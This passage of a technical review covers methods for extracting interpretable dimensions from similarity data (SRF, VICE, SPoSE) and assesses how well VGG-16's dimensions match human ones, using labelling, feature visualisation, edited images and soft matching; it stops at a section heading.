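SPoSE and VICE need odd-one-out choices. Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF) starts from a similarity matrix instead, so it also works on ratings, brain recordings and network activations. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, look for the non-negative embedding W whose dot products come closest to the observed similarities:

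minimise ½ ‖M ⊙ (S − WWᵀ)‖² over all W ≥ 0

M is a table with 1 for each pair whose similarity was measured and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. Missing pairs therefore add nothing to the sum, but the fitted W still predicts their similarity. The objective has no separate sparsity penalty because non-negativity by itself tends to produce many zeros.

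For odd-one-out data, each pair's similarity gets a small correction, which matters most for pairs that appeared only a few times. If people kept a pair together in six of eight triplets, its corrected similarity is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7.

The number of dimensions must also be chosen. The usual approach is to hide some similarities, fit embeddings of different sizes to the rest and keep the size that best predicts the hidden ones. This works badly for similarity matrices, because the entries depend on each other. With one dimension, the similarity of objects 2 and 3 is always S₁₂ × S₁₃ / S₁₁. If S₁₁ is 1, S₁₂ is 0.5 and S₁₃ is 0.4, then S₂₃ must be 0.2, so hiding it provides no test. Without noise, about 64,000 well-chosen pairs would determine all 1.7 million THINGS similarities in a 35-dimensional embedding. Larger embeddings would predict the hidden values just as well, and with noisy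 data the procedure tends to choose too many dimensions. SRF therefore first sets aside most of the matrix, so that the remaining entries are too few to determine the rest, and runs the hidden-value test on those.

Mahner and colleagues tested SRF on artificial similarity matrices made from known dimensions. It estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods, and moderate noise reduced recovery only slightly. Recovery depended more on how the dimensions were distributed over the objects. It was accurate when each object had high values on only a few dimensions, but declined as the dimensions became more diffuse and overlapping. The cat at (1, 0.5) illustrates the same weakness, which appears here in a realistic fitting procedure.

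A further simulation compared how well SRF and RSA detect a single known property. The artificial objects varied on four independent factors, which all contributed to the similarity matrix before noise was added. For each factor, RSA correlated a matrix based on that factor alone with the full noisy matrix. Even without noise, this correlation is only about 0.5 if the factors contribute equally, because each accounts for a quarter of the variance. If noise then doubles the variance, the correlation drops to about 0.35. SRF first split the matrix into dimensions, matched each to a factor and tested the dimension against that factor. It detected the factors at noise levels where RSA missed them. Its advantage was larger when the properties came from the SPoSE embedding, where some dimensions contribute very little to the overall similarity.

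However, the conditions favoured SRF. The artificial similarities were dot products of non-negative properties, as SRF assumes, and SRF was given the correct number of dimensions. RSA tested each factor alone, although it can also fit several model matrices together, much as Jozwik and colleagues weighted the parts of their models. The simulation still supports the more general point that a property can be present in a similarity matrix but have little effect on an overall correlation.

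On the 4.7 million human choices, SRF selected 35 dimensions, about half as many as the 66 in the published SPoSE embedding. SRF predicted 63.97% of held-out choices, and SPoSE predicted 64.12%.

### Measuring reproducibility

All three methods can get stuck in a local optimum, an embedding that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Different random starts can lead to different local optima, so researchers fit the embedding repeatedly and check how consistently the same dimensions reappear. They first have to match the dimensions across runs, because their order is arbitrary.

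Most dimensions reappear when a model is fitted again, but a noticeable minority do not. Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE eleven more times and got between 47 and 50 dimensions each time. On average, 38.75 of these had a counterpart in another run with a correlation of at least 0.8. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared VICE and SPoSE over twenty starts, using a similar threshold. On THINGS, 87% of VICE dimensions and 81% of SPoSE dimensions passed it. On a set of 36 foods, the figures were 87% for VICE and 63% for SPoSE.

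Using the same objects to choose the best match and to measure its correlation exaggerates the agreement, since some of the best match's advantage is luck. Mahner and colleagues (2025) fitted each embedding 32 times from different random starts. To avoid the exaggeration, they used the odd-numbered objects to find each dimension's closest counterpart in every other run, then computed the correlation between the two on the even-numbered objects.

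They averaged these correlations after a Fisher transformation, which stretches the compressed scale near 1, and then converted the average back. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, average to 0.77 this way instead of 0.70. For the final analysis, they kept the run with the highest average reproducibility. The split keeps chance matches from inflating the score, but every run still used the same choices from the same people.

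### Are the dimensions products of the method?

High reproducibility shows that a dimension isn't an accident of the random start, but not that people use it, because a distorting assumption will distort every run in the same way. If a penalty merges "furry" and "four-legged" in one run, it will probably merge them in all 32. The two tied answers in the cat-and-ball example would alternate between runs, but any slight imbalance in the objects would break the tie and produce the same false axes consistently.

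The number of dimensions depends on the method. The same 4.7 million choices gave 66 dimensions with SPoSE, 68 with VICE and 35 with SRF. SRF may give fewer because it merges properties that the other methods separate, or because the other methods split single properties into several dimensions. Agreement between the three methods is not independent support, because Francisco Pereira and Martin Hebart helped to develop all of them and each assumes that similarity is a sum of non-negative contributions.

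*Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports a milder version of this problem. Its five best VICE embeddings of similarity judgements about wood had five to nine dimensions, depending on the settings. The paper concludes that the dimensions largely kept their meaning, and reports that the similarity matrices of the other four embeddings correlated with that of the best at 0.92 on average. This correlation alone can't show that the dimensions kept their meaning, since embeddings with different axes can have identical similarity matrices.

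Evidence from outside the fitting procedure is more informative. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau, 2025) applied SPoSE to videos of actions and tested whether the resulting 28 dimensions were only an effect of the modelling. For each dimension, 21 new participants saw a scale illustrated with example videos but no description, and rated 20 other videos on it. Similarities computed from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the model. People can therefore recognise what the examples have in common and apply it to new videos, so the dimensions are unlikely to be meaningless. A dimension could still combine two properties, however, because participants might learn to rate a mixture if the examples showed it clearly enough.

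Zheng and colleagues predicted each SPoSE dimension from a weighted combination of properties that other people had listed for the same objects, such as "made of metal" or "is red". The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.58. Because the property lists came from a different task, this match supports the view that the dimensions carry information people have about objects. The predictions typically drew on several properties at once, which fits the suspicion that some dimensions are composites.

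In their 2025 comparison of people and VGG-16, Mahner and colleagues applied VICE to both, so differences between the two embeddings can't come from using different methods. But VICE's assumptions may suit one system better than the other. VICE favours sparse dimensions, so it may recover the properties that VGG-16 encodes less faithfully if they are more diffuse and overlapping than the human ones. Part of a mismatch between a human dimension and a network dimension could then be a recovery error, and repeating the fit from 32 random starts would not reveal that error if it were systematic.

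## Testing whether a dimension tracks one property

VICE returns each dimension as a column of numbers without a name. To name it, researchers look at the images with the highest values. If these show ferns, lettuces and lawns, one person might call the dimension "green" and another "plant". Both names fit these images, but a dimension that tracks green should have higher values for green bottles than for red maple leaves, while one that tracks plants should have the reverse.

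### Conditions for a property-specific dimension

A property-specific dimension tracks a single property across all images. It has to meet four conditions, and meeting one doesn't guarantee the others.

A dimension that tracks one property must be high on things that have the property and low on things that lack it. A dimension that is high on ferns and lettuces but near zero on cacti and bare winter trees isn't a "plant" dimension, even if the name fits its top images. Similarly, a "green" dimension can't be high on a red maple leaf. The table gives invented values for three dimensions that are easy to confuse.

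| Image | Green | Plant | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green bottle | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red maple leaf | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brick | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fern gets the maximum value on all three dimensions and the brick gets the minimum, so only the bottle and the leaf, which each have one property without the other, distinguish the dimensions. Mahner and colleagues report that some of VGG-16's dimensions appeared to be mixtures like this, combining a visual and a semantic property (for example, "green and organic").

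The value should also be stable across images of the same object, as long as the property stays the same. An "animal" dimension should give a dog about the same value whether it is on a lawn, on a sofa or asleep with its face hidden. A "green" dimension doesn't have to be stable across photographs of apples, because some apples are red. So a researcher has to check whether the property varied too before counting variation in the value against a dimension.

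Finally, the value should change when only that property changes, and stay about the same when only other properties change. Recolouring the fern red should lower a "green" dimension and leave a "plant" dimension alone. If two properties always occur together in the available photographs, this is the only condition that can separate them. The condition is hard to test on semantic dimensions, because no edit can turn a dog into something other than an animal without changing how it looks. A realistic toy dog comes close, but its fur and eyes still look different.

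No real dimension will meet these conditions perfectly, because properties such as greenness come in degrees and the fitted values contain noise. The test is therefore how often a dimension breaks the conditions and by how much.

### What people saw in the dimensions

Mahner and colleagues asked 12 people to label VGG-16's 70 dimensions. For each dimension, people saw 30 photographs in five rows of six. The top row showed the photographs with the highest values, and the rows below showed those from the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles of the ranking. Each person gave up to five labels per dimension, and the researchers displayed the six most frequent. Computer crashes left three people's data incomplete. Some labels were semantic, such as food or technology, and others were visual, such as round, green or stringy.

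Mahner and colleagues labelled each human dimension by finding the most similar dimension in the 2020 SPoSE embedding and reusing the labels that people had given to that one. A human label therefore describes a closely related dimension rather than the one it is attached to.

Two experts from the laboratory also judged whether each dimension reflected a single concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret. They didn't know whether a dimension came from people or a network. They agreed 90% of the time, and a third rater resolved the remaining cases. Mahner and colleagues report in their supplement that the dimensions rated uninterpretable explained 8.02% of the variance in VGG-16's embedding and 3.83% in the human one.

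Labelling mainly tests whether a dimension has low values for things that lack the property. If bottles and bricks had very high values on a "plant" dimension, some of them would appear in the grid. But the grid can't reveal plants with low values, because roughly 16,400 of the 24,102 photographs rank below its bottom row. The lower rows help a little, since an unexpected object there may suggest that a label is too simple, but labellers were asked for the best descriptions of a dimension, not for exceptions to them.

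### Predicting a dimension for new images

The other tests need dimension values for new images, such as a recoloured version of a photograph. VICE doesn't supply these, because it fits values only for the images in the triplets. Mahner and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from the 4,096 activations in VGG-16's penultimate layer to each dimension:

ŷ_j = b_j + Σ a_ju z_u

Here ŷ_j is the predicted value on dimension j, z_u is the activation of unit u, a_ju is that unit's weight, and b_j is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty, called ℓ2 regularisation, discourages large weights that would mostly fit quirks of particular photographs.

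The map predicted the dimensions well, with an R² above 75% for every dimension and above 85% for most. A researcher can now pass any image through VGG-16, apply the map and get a value for each dimension.

A high R² doesn't support any of the four conditions. If "green" and "plant" are each a weighted sum of activations, their average is one too, so the map can predict the mixture just as accurately. The map also leaves some variance unexplained, up to a quarter for the dimensions it predicts worst. It may be less accurate on edited or generated images than on ordinary photographs, because those images may produce unusual activations.

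### Heat maps

Mahner and colleagues next used Grad-CAM, a standard technique for finding the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Researchers usually apply it to a class score, such as the score for "dog", but Mahner and colleagues applied it to the predicted value of a dimension. A forward pass through the network computes this value from the image. A backward pass then computes gradients, which measure how much the value would change if each activation changed slightly. Combining these gradients across a layer's feature maps, the grids that record where in the image each feature occurs, gives a heat map of the regions that most influence the value.

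The published examples cover three images, including a torch and a wine glass. Different dimensions drew on different regions of the same image, and the regions agreed with the labels people had given the dimensions. This is some evidence about the effect of altering a property, because a heat map estimates where a small change to the image would affect the dimension. If the heat map for a dimension labelled "animal" highlighted the grass around a dog, that would be evidence against the label.

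However, a heat map shows which region of an image matters but not which property of that region. For the fern, both a "green" and a "plant" dimension would highlight the leaves. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which introduces a method discussed below, makes the same criticism of heat maps in general.

### Images that maximise a dimension

Activation maximisation is another way to find out what drives a dimension. It involves generating images that score as high on the dimension as possible. Changing pixels freely tends to produce noisy patterns that people can't interpret, so Mahner and colleagues used StyleGAN-XL, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image.

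They first generated images from 100,000 random latent vectors, predicted the dimension values of each image, and selected the images with the highest values on the dimension of interest. They then adjusted the latent vectors of those images in small steps to minimise

L = −α ŷ_j − β log p(ŷ_j | z)

where z is the list of VGG-16 activations for the generated image, and α and β set the balance between the two terms. Only the latent vector changed during this process. StyleGAN-XL, VGG-16 and the linear map stayed fixed.

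The first term rewards a high value on dimension j. The second rewards specificity by concentrating probability on dimension j, which can happen without raising that dimension's value. Suppose p is a softmax across three dimensions with predicted values of 3, 2 and 0, which gives the first dimension a probability of 0.71. If the second value falls to 0, that probability rises to 0.91, although the first value is still 3. If all three values instead rise by 1, the probability stays at 0.71 and only the first term improves. Together, the two terms favour images that are high on dimension j and low on the others.

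The generated images scored high on their dimensions and seemed to match the labels. Mahner and colleagues show ten of them for each example dimension beside the ten highest-scoring photographs. As with the labels, this mostly tests whether things without the property can score very high. Generating bricks for a "plant" dimension, for example, would have exposed a failure.

The specificity term only separates a dimension from the other dimensions in the embedding, so it doesn't rule out a dimension that mixes properties. If one dimension mixes "green" with "plant" and no other dimension represents either property alone, a picture of a fern satisfies both terms. StyleGAN-XL also learned from photographs, where green things are often plants, so its images are likely to show the two properties together.

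### Edited images

Editing an image can separate properties that usually occur together. The supplement by Mahner and colleagues gives three examples: a white toilet recoloured black, a set of bottles made more curved, and a manhole given a different background. They compared each image's predicted dimension values before and after the edit. Dimensions that appeared to represent the altered property rose or fell largely as the researchers had predicted, while some others stayed about the same.

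Editing an image is the most direct test of whether changing a property alone changes the dimension. It also helps test stability, since an edit can change the background and leave the object the same. But the edits are illustrations, not a large sample, so they can't show how often a dimension would respond as its label predicts. A single edit can also change more than one property. Turning a toilet from white to black makes it darker and may change its contrast with the wall. If this edit lowered a "white" dimension, it would show that whiteness, or something that changed with it, affects the value in this image, but the dimension could still be low for many other white objects.

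None of these tests systematically compared the 13 photographs of each THINGS object, although VGG-16's embedding has a value for each one. The human embedding doesn't allow this comparison, because people saw only one photograph of each object.

### Objects that have the property but score low

The labels, heat maps, generated images and edits all seemed to confirm that VGG-16's dimensions represent recognisable properties, but they could not establish this because most of them rely on images that already score high on the dimension. An object that has the property but scores low won't appear in a grid of top images, and an optimiser that searches for high values won't produce it.

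Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded how strongly individual units in AlexNet responded to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that activated one hidden unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which made it a butterfly detector by an existing standard. But those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch butterfly photographs in the collection, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. AlexNet must have recognised those 72 using other units, since it had classified them correctly.

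Lowering the threshold for a "high" activation would include more of the butterfly images, but also more images of other things. At the threshold that Gale and colleagues calculated as the best compromise, almost all the images that passed showed something other than a Monarch butterfly. This is partly because the butterflies are rare. If 1% of the other photographs passed the threshold, they would outnumber all the butterflies by nearly six to one. But rarity doesn't explain why so many butterflies had low activations.

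These figures describe a single unit. A VICE dimension can draw on a whole layer, so it might capture butterflies that one unit misses. A dimension can still be tested the same way, by taking all the images that have a property, finding the share with high values, and doing the same for images that lack it. THINGS makes this practical for some semantic dimensions because it sorts objects into categories such as animals, food and furniture. Mahner and colleagues instead found the exceptions by looking for images on which matched human and network dimensions disagreed. They concluded that only this direct comparison had revealed the limitations of their visualisations.

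### The reliability of feature visualisation

Feature visualisation means creating images that strongly activate part of a network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trace it to work by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Researchers then spent years making the images look more natural, but it was less clear how much they revealed about a network's response to ordinary photographs.

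Gale and colleagues tested whether people could interpret individual AlexNet units. They generated 100 images for each of many units and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For output units, which are each trained to respond to a single class, people said yes 71.2% of the time. For units in two hidden layers, they said yes only about 21% of the time. In those layers, fewer than 5% of the units had images in which at least 80% of people saw something in common. Even for these units, what people named matched the photograph that activated the unit most in only about a third of cases in one layer and a quarter in the other.

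Geirhos and colleagues first showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. They then asked whether visualisations of untampered networks are also misleading. If an image generated for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a cat photograph does.

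They tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier, by correlating the activations that different images produced in each layer. They put the results on a scale with two reference points:

score = (s_visualisation − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

The three values of s are the average correlations between visualisations and photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network processed the images along the same path.

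This result may not apply to the StyleGAN-XL images. Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisations that start from random noise, and a generator trained to produce realistic images may do better. They acknowledge that passing the check isn't enough to make a visualisation trustworthy.

Their mathematical argument applies however realistic the images are. A visualisation shows where a function reaches its maximum, or at best its maximum and minimum, so a viewer learns little about its values elsewhere. In the earlier table, the "green", "plant" and mixed dimensions all have a maximum of 1 at the fern and a minimum of 0 at the brick. Someone who knew only these two points would have to guess the value for the green bottle, and a guess of 0.5 would be right for the mixed dimension but off by 0.5 for the other two.

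Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading such visualisations can guarantee an error smaller than half the range between minimum and maximum for neural networks in general. The same holds for several simpler kinds of function. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations may still be a good guide to many actual units, but we can't tell which ones from the images alone. Photographs with intermediate values, such as those in the lower rows of the labelling grid, add information that the proof leaves out. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualisation to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods.

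Later work has made the images more natural. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a real photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen feature. A penalty keeps the activations in an early layer close to those of the original photograph. The resulting images pass the check that conventional visualisations fail, because their activations correlate with those of photographs from the same class even more strongly than the photographs' activations correlate with each other.

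But the optimisation can also add features that the network did not find in the original image. For example, accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produces bus-like features. *Feature Accentuation* therefore uses a heat map to hide changes in regions that did not contribute to the feature. Accentuated images were of little benefit to people in a test where they chose which of two new images would strongly activate a feature. Participants were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% after seeing the photographs that activated the feature most, and 58.4% after seeing accentuated images, with a standard error of about five percentage points for each figure.

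Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, instead guide the optimisation with feature statistics from real images and a measure of which parts of the network are relevant. They report more understandable images than earlier methods across several network architectures. Clearer images should make a dimension easier to label, but they still show only what raises its value, so they can't reveal a plant that leaves a "plant" dimension near zero.

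## Matching human dimensions with network dimensions

Category labels can show which plants a "plant" dimension misses, but there is no similar list of string-like objects. A human embedding can be used instead, because it gives every object a value on dimensions derived from people's choices. Mahner and colleagues therefore looked for dimension correspondence between people and VGG-16, which is object-by-object agreement between one human dimension and one network dimension.

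### The two embeddings

VICE produced 68 dimensions from 4.7 million human choices on 1,854 photographs, and 70 from 20 million simulated VGG-16 choices on 24,102 photographs of the same objects. Mahner and colleagues checked how well the human embedding reproduced human similarities and how well the VGG-16 embedding reproduced the network's.

Similarities computed from VGG-16's 70 dimensions captured 84.03% of the variance in similarities computed directly from its activations. The human dimensions are harder to check because each pair of objects appeared together only about eight times, so the check was limited to the 48 objects that have judgements on every triplet. The 68 human dimensions captured 82.85% of the variance in the measured similarities of those objects, or 91.20% of the variance that any model could explain.

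### The overall correlation

Mahner and colleagues first compared the embeddings using ordinary RSA. They computed a similarity matrix from each one, and the two matrices had an overall correlation of 0.55, or about 30% shared variance.

Some of the shortfall could come from imperfect embeddings. A standard correction for measurement error divides the correlation by each embedding's correlation with what it is meant to capture. Those correlations are the square roots of the shares above, 0.955 for people and 0.917 for VGG-16, which gives 0.55 / (0.955 × 0.917) = 0.63, or about 39% of the variance. Mahner and colleagues do not make this correction. It assumes that the errors in the two embeddings are unrelated, and the human figure comes from only 48 objects, so 0.63 is a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that measurement error does not explain most of the difference between people and VGG-16.

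### Pairing each human dimension with a network dimension

Mahner and colleagues compared 68 human dimensions with 70 network dimensions, which gives 4,760 possible pairs. For each human dimension, they looked for the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. One version of the matching let several human dimensions share the same network dimension, while the other used each network dimension no more than once.

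The two versions can give quite different results. The table shows invented correlations between two human dimensions and three network dimensions.

| Human dimension | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Pet | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If network dimensions can be reused, "animal" and "pet" both match A, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.70, which hides the network's lack of a separate dimension for pets. Without reuse, the result depends on how the pairs are chosen. Taking the strongest pair first matches "animal" with A and leaves "pet" with a correlation of 0.10. Choosing the pairs with the highest total correlation matches "animal" with B and "pet" with A, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.70. Mahner and colleagues do not say which rule they used, so a low correlation in the version without reuse could partly reflect the order in which pairs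 were chosen.

The best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, or 64% shared variance. Only a few pairs came this close, and correlations declined gradually across the rest. Chance can't explain the best matches. Across 1,854 objects, two unrelated dimensions would typically correlate at about ±0.02, and the best match among 70 such dimensions would reach only about 0.06. A few objects with very large values could raise these figures, but not to 0.80.

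Both versions start from the human dimensions, so a network dimension with no human counterpart, such as C, doesn't lower any of the correlations. At least two of VGG-16's 70 dimensions are left unpaired when reuse isn't allowed, and possibly many more when it is. The pairing therefore shows how well the network covers the human dimensions, but not how much else the network represents.

### Adding network dimensions one at a time

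The overall correlation of 0.55 could have come from a few well-matched dimensions. To test this, Mahner and colleagues ran a cumulative RSA. They ranked the network dimensions by how well each matched a human dimension, computed a similarity matrix from the best-matched dimension alone, and correlated it with the human matrix. They then added the remaining dimensions one at a time in rank order, recalculating the matrix and the correlation after each addition.

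It took 40 dimensions to reach 95% of the variance. Mahner and colleagues do not say what the percentage refers to, but it most plausibly means 95% of the variance that the full network embedding explains. It can't mean 95% of all the variance in human similarities, because the full embedding explains only about 30% of that. On that reading, 40 dimensions explain about 29% of the human variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.55 for the full embedding.

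Mahner and colleagues conclude that a small number of well-aligned dimensions does not account for the overall similarity. Their result supports this for the top-ranked dimensions, but 40 isn't necessarily the smallest number that could reach 95%. The ranking reflects how well a dimension matches a human one, not how many similarities it affects. A dimension shared by 20 objects raises the similarity of 190 pairs, whereas one shared by 500 objects raises it for 124,750. If some dimensions shared by many objects came late in the ranking, a different order could reach 95% with fewer dimensions.

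The cumulative analysis also doesn't test whether the added dimensions correspond to human ones. Several network dimensions can together reproduce human similarities even if none of them closely matches a human dimension, as in the earlier example of the rotated "animal" and "round" axes.

### Images on which matched dimensions disagree

The most informative step was to look at individual images. For each matched pair of dimensions, Mahner and colleagues found images with high values on both dimensions, only the human dimension, or only the network dimension. The published examples come from three strongly correlated pairs, so they show disagreement even where the match is comparatively good.

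Images with high values on both dimensions had similar visual and semantic properties. This is consistent with the labels and generated images described earlier, which were also based on high values. Differences appeared in the other two groups.

In one pair of animal-related dimensions, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network dimension was very low for some of them. The network dimension was also high for some things that are not animals, such as natural objects, cages and mesh. Because of both mismatches, it does not meet the basic condition for a property-specific "animal" dimension.

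In one pair of string-related dimensions, images with high values on the human dimension were string-like, but the network dimension also had high values for objects that were not. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the network dimension may reflect thin, curvy objects or some specific property of the images. They conclude that VGG-16's dimensions approximate human ones but lack the consistency expected of property-specific dimensions.

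When two dimensions correlate imperfectly, some images will be high on one and low on the other, even if both dimensions are noisy measurements of the same property. The content of those images therefore matters. Random noise would be unlikely to produce a group of cages and mesh, which look alike but have nothing to do with being an animal.

The examples show that the animal-related dimension has exceptions, but not how common they are, so it could miss 5% of animals or 40%. Mahner and colleagues do not state what values counted as high or low, or how many images fell into each group.

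### The same correlation with different errors

Two dimensions can be highly correlated and still differ on many objects. Suppose 20 of 100 objects are animals, and the human dimension is 1 for these and 0 for everything else. The network dimension is 1 for 16 of the animals and for four non-animals.

| | Network 1 | Network 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not an animal | 4 | 76 | 80 |
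| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

For values of 0 and 1, the Pearson correlation is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

r = (16 × 76 − 4 × 4) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75

A correlation of 0.75 would be near the top of the range Mahner and colleagues found, but the network dimension still misses a fifth of the animals, and a fifth of the objects it marks are not animals.

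Other patterns of error give almost the same correlation.

| Network dimension | Animals with a value above 0 | Other objects with a value above 0 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses some animals and includes other objects | 16 of 20 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Only misses animals | 12 of 20 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Only includes other objects | 20 of 20 | 11 | 0.75 |
| Includes every animal, but unevenly | 20 of 20 (7 at 1, 13 at 0.2) | 0 | 0.75 |

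The last dimension separates animals from everything else perfectly. Its correlation is below 1 only because its values are much higher for some animals than for others. A correlation of 0.75 is therefore not enough to tell whether a dimension has exceptions or what kind they are. That requires looking at the images with low values as well as those with high ones.

### How far the comparison supports the conclusion

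The human embedding is based on one photograph of each object and the network embedding on 13, so the network embedding also had to account for differences between photographs of the same object, such as lighting and background. Mahner and colleagues do not say how they reduced the 13 photographs to one value per object for the matching. In a separate analysis, they kept only the 1,854 photographs that people had seen, but this did not change the dimensions, because VICE had already fitted them to all 24,102 photographs.

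Most pairs of images also never appeared together, because the 20 million network triplets contain only 60 million pairs, while 24,102 images form about 290 million. The network's choices contain no random noise, which partly makes up for this. Fitting a new network embedding to the same 1,854 photographs would show whether the animal-related mismatch depends on the image set.

Differences in the task seem less important. People were told to focus on the object, and they might have used the background more if asked to consider the whole image. Mahner and colleagues tested this in their supplement by giving each instruction to a separate group. Both groups judged the same 300 triplets, with 80 judgements per triplet in each group. Their answers correlated at 0.872, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.874 noise ceiling for the group that focused on the object. The wording therefore probably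 had little effect on human choices, so if VGG-16 relies on backgrounds and people don't, the instructions probably don't explain the difference.

The main comparison uses only the penultimate layer. The supplement reports embeddings for an early, a middle and a late convolutional layer of VGG-16, which were less similar to people overall. But one of those layers could still have an animal dimension that matches the human one better. The mismatch therefore applies only to the dimensions that VICE found in the penultimate layer, not to everything VGG-16 encodes about animals.

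The comparison also lacks a human benchmark for matched dimensions. Researchers could create one by dividing the human participants into two groups, fitting a separate embedding to each group's choices, and matching the dimensions. Mahner and colleagues do not report such a test, and their reproducibility scores cannot replace it because every run used the same choices.

Without that benchmark, it is hard to judge how low the correlations are. If the "animal" dimensions of two groups of people correlated at 0.95, a human–network correlation of 0.80 would leave a substantial gap. If they correlated at 0.82, VGG-16 would match one group almost as well as the other group does. The problem is greater for the minority of VICE dimensions that are hard to reproduce even from the same choices.

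The evidence from specific errors depends less on this benchmark. A second group of people would probably disagree with the first about how animal-like a sponge or a teddy bear is, but it is hard to imagine them treating mesh as an animal. The disagreement images are therefore better evidence of a qualitative difference than the correlations are.

### Soft matching

Researchers who compare networks also need to decide which parts to pair. Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that if a unit can be matched more than once, a network with many units tends to look similar to every other network, because it is likely to contain a good match for any given unit. Two networks with nothing in common can both score 1 against a third network that contains the units of both.

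Their alternative, soft matching, requires every unit in both networks to take part. If one network has N units and the other has M, each unit in the first distributes a total weight of 1/N among its matches, and each unit in the second receives a total of 1/M. The method chooses the weights P that give the highest weighted average of the correlations r:

score = max Σ P_ab r_ab

When soft matching is applied to the earlier table of invented correlations, "animal" and "pet" each distribute a weight of 1/2, and A, B and C each receive 1/3. In the best solution, "animal" gives 1/3 to B and 1/6 to A, while "pet" gives 1/6 to A and 1/3 to C. The score is 0.75/3 + 0.80/6 + 0.70/6 + 0.10/3 = 0.53. Matching with reuse gives an average of 0.75 starting from the human dimensions and 0.55 starting from the network dimensions. Soft matching gives the same score in both directions and takes the unmatched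 dimension C into account.

A stricter option is to discard doubtful pairs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps two units only if each is the other's closest match, and calls such pairs "Rosetta Neurons". In the table, this rule would keep only the pair "animal" and A. "Pet" also matches A best, but A matches "animal" better. The rule gives more trustworthy pairs but ignores any dimension that lacks a clear counterpart.

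Pairing individual units makes sense only if their axes are meaningful. Khosla and Williams tested this by measuring the soft-matching score as they gradually rotated one network's activations towards random axes. Such rotations don't change RSA or CKA scores, but the soft-matching score fell steadily for networks with different starting weights, architectures and training images. The axes therefore agree across networks more than chance would predict. Khosla and Williams suggest that this may be because the function that sets negative values to zero acts on each unit separately, which could favour some axes over others.

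Comparing soft matching with a method that allows rotation can show how much agreement depends on the axes. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes both soft matching and Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best lines up two representations. Both give an average correlation between units. For the rotated "animal" and "round" axes, Procrustes alignment would give 1, while one-to-one matching would give 0.71.

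A stricter measure can also reveal differences that a flexible one misses. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with human brain recordings. Linear regression gave similar rankings for all the networks and for three visual processing streams in the brain, but soft matching showed that the classifiers fitted the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, better than the other two.

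Soft matching the human and VGG-16 embeddings would give a symmetric score that includes all 138 dimensions. But the score would still be a single number, and it wouldn't reveal the cages and mesh.

### When mixing lowers the match

A poor match between individual units doesn't always mean that two networks represent different things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by using each unit for several features. Two networks could then contain the same features but mix them differently across their units.

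Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much mixing features in one unit lowers its correlation with a matching unit in another network. If one unit represents a single feature and its counterpart mixes that feature equally with two unrelated ones, the two units correlate at only 1/√3, or about 0.58. For an equal mixture of n unrelated features, the correlation is 1/√n.

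Longon and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of small networks that compressed 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they mixed their shared features differently. To separate the mixtures, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a longer list of features that are mostly zero. The soft-matching score then rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, possibly because the two smallest networks had few features in common.

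The results for full-sized image classifiers were also mixed. In ResNet-50, the score rose at a deep layer but fell at an intermediate one, while in a vision transformer it rose at both. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the true features of these networks, so the autoencoders may have created some of the similarity instead of uncovering it. Separating the features can also introduce errors. When they used linear regression to predict one network's separated features from another's, the scores were usually lower than for the original units.

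The human–VGG-16 comparison avoids part of this problem because it matches dimensions of the whole layer rather than single units. But VICE may still leave some properties mixed in one dimension. If a network dimension gave equal weight to "animal" and an unrelated property, its correlation with a pure human "animal" dimension could not exceed 0.71, even if the network represented animals perfectly well.

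### Concept-based similarity

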